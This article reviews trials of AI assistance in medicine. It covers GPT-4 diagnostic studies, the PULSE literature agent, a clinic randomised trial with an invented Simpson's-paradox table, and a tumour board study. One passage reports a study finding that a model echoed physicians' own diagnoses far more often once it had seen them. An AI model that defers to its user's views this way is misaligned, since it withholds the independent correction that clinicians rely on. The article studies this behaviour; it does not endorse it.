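The odds of treatment failure in the trial were about 8% higher with the tool before adjustment and 23% lower after it. The result probably changed because the two groups of patients drew on the clinics in different proportions. The trial randomised officers, not patients, and some clinics ended up with far more patients in one group. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients treated with the tool and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of those treated with the tool and 13% of the others.

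This matters if treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, perhaps because their patients are sicker. The table shows an invented example with two clinics.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 81 of 3,000 (2.7%) | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 90 of 4,000 (2.25%) | 72 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

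The tool reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined results look worse with it because three-quarters of the patients treated with the tool were at the clinic with sicker patients. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide to the tool's effect, but it is still imprecise because the trial recorded only 196 failures across 16 clinics. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their method pulls a clinic's estimate towards the overall average when that clinic has few failures.

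### Should the doctor or the model answer first?

Other trials have used written cases, which let researchers score every answer and compare doctors with the model. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that the physicians had written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but they didn't test these explanations.

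Later studies changed the task or the order of work. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 physicians cases that required decisions about testing and treatment. Half could use GPT-4 however they liked, so this trial also tested access to a chatbot rather than the evaluation of a draft.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 with special instructions and varied when they used it. One group read the model's analysis of a case before answering. The other group, the only one to get feedback on a draft, answered first and then pasted their answers into the model along with the case. The model gave its own analysis, compared it with theirs and criticised both, and the physicians could then revise their answers.

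In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) used 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease and PULSE, a system that searches the medical literature. Five junior specialists made a diagnosis, then read PULSE's and could change their own, which the researchers call a serial arrangement. Three other junior specialists and three residents worked concurrently, with PULSE's output available from the start. PULSE did not receive anyone's draft diagnosis.

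The table shows average scores for the first two studies and, for the third, the share of cases in which the main diagnosis was correct. Ranges run from the lowest-scoring physician to the highest.

| Study and arrangement | What the model read | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, free use of a chatbot | Whatever the physician typed | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
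| Everett and colleagues, model first | The case | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician first | The case and the physician's answers | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Huang and colleagues, physician first (serial) | The case | 34.6% | 47.6–56.1% | 57.3% |
| Huang and colleagues, model throughout (concurrent) | The case | – | 45.1–62.2% | 57.3% |

Physicians using AI did not beat the AI alone in either of the first two studies. In the third, none of the five serial users beat PULSE. At least two of the six concurrent users did, but the best of them correctly diagnosed only four more cases than PULSE (51 versus 47).

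A written case already contains the facts that a physician would normally have to collect, so these results don't show that adding a physician is useless. The comparisons with the AI alone are also imprecise. Goh and colleagues ran GPT-4 only 25 times, and their result is compatible with physicians who use GPT-4 doing anywhere from nine points worse to seven points better than the model alone.

Part of the benefit in that trial may have come from longer answers. The graders gave credit for correct points and took nothing off for wrong ones, so writing more could only help a score. Adjusting for length reduced the advantage of using GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7. The share of answers that could have caused severe harm was almost the same in both groups, at 7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without.

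Everett and colleagues found little overall difference between reading the model's output first and reading it second. The group that read it first scored three points higher, which could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which most affect a patient, that group scored 8.9 points higher.

Content steering may be one reason, because a model that repeats a physician's diagnoses is less likely to correct them. The researchers had told the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. Even so, in a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them and 3% when it hadn't.

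The feedback still seems to have helped. After reading it, physicians who had answered first improved their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. However, no group revised its answers without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. The physicians also saw the model's own analysis together with its criticism of theirs, so it's unclear from the trial which of the two changed their minds. Their first answers are also the 75% baseline for both rows of the table.

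In Huang and colleagues' study, the serial users corrected 35–47% of their wrong diagnoses after reading PULSE's, which outweighed the correct diagnoses they abandoned. They also ended up agreeing with PULSE much more than the concurrent specialists did. The correlation between a specialist being right and PULSE being right was 0.72 to 0.88 for serial users and 0.29 to 0.60 for concurrent ones.

The comparison is weak evidence that forming an opinion first makes physicians more likely to defer to AI, because the groups were very small and contained different people. The serial users were also seeing each case for a second time, with PULSE's answer as the main new information, so the obvious options were to keep their own diagnosis or adopt PULSE's.

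Physicians can also follow bad advice. Bokov and colleagues cite a randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and showing them visual explanations of the AI's output didn't prevent this. A doctor who writes her pneumonia plan before consulting a model at least has a record of what she thought, so she can see what the advice changed.

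### Changing a plan that is already settled

A tumour board is a meeting at which surgeons, radiologists and other specialists agree on treatment for cancer patients. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, counted how often a model's output changed a board's decision. Before the meetings, two small models running on an ordinary laptop wrote recommendations for 17 patients. The board decided as usual and only then read the recommendations. An ethics committee had ruled that the board could change its decision only if a model raised something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

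The board changed one of its 17 recommendations. It added a follow-up examination after one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, flagged an incidental scan finding that nobody had followed up. With so few patients, the true rate of such changes could be anywhere from nearly zero to 29%.

Members were more positive in their questionnaires. In 30% of their ratings, they said that Gemma's output could improve the board's decision, but in 27% they said that it contained something potentially hazardous to the patient. The board read 34 recommendations, some of them risky, to find one omission. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the omission is and how long the reading takes. Larger models would probably make fewer hazardous suggestions, but the study didn't test any.

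The models wrote plans without seeing the board's decision, so they were generating plans rather than evaluating a supplied one. The specialists did the evaluating, by comparing their own plan with a model's.

The low rate of change doesn't show that the other 16 decisions were right. Gemma's first choice of treatment matched the board's for only six patients, and the board kept its own choice each time they differed. The board may have had good reasons, since members found several factual errors in the models' output. But specialists who have just reached agreement may also be reluctant to reopen the decision, and the ethics committee's rule made reopening it even less likely.

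Like the tumour board, GiveWell's staff formed their own views before reading a model's output, then counted the points worth acting on. That count doesn't show how much the critiques improved their research, because no comparable group of researchers worked without them.

A stronger test would give randomly chosen scientists AI feedback on their proposals and have reviewers compare the revised versions without knowing who had received it. As with Penda's records, the reviewers would need to separate changes to the plan from changes to its description, because a scientist who responds to criticism by explaining her control group more clearly may get a higher rating for the same experiment.
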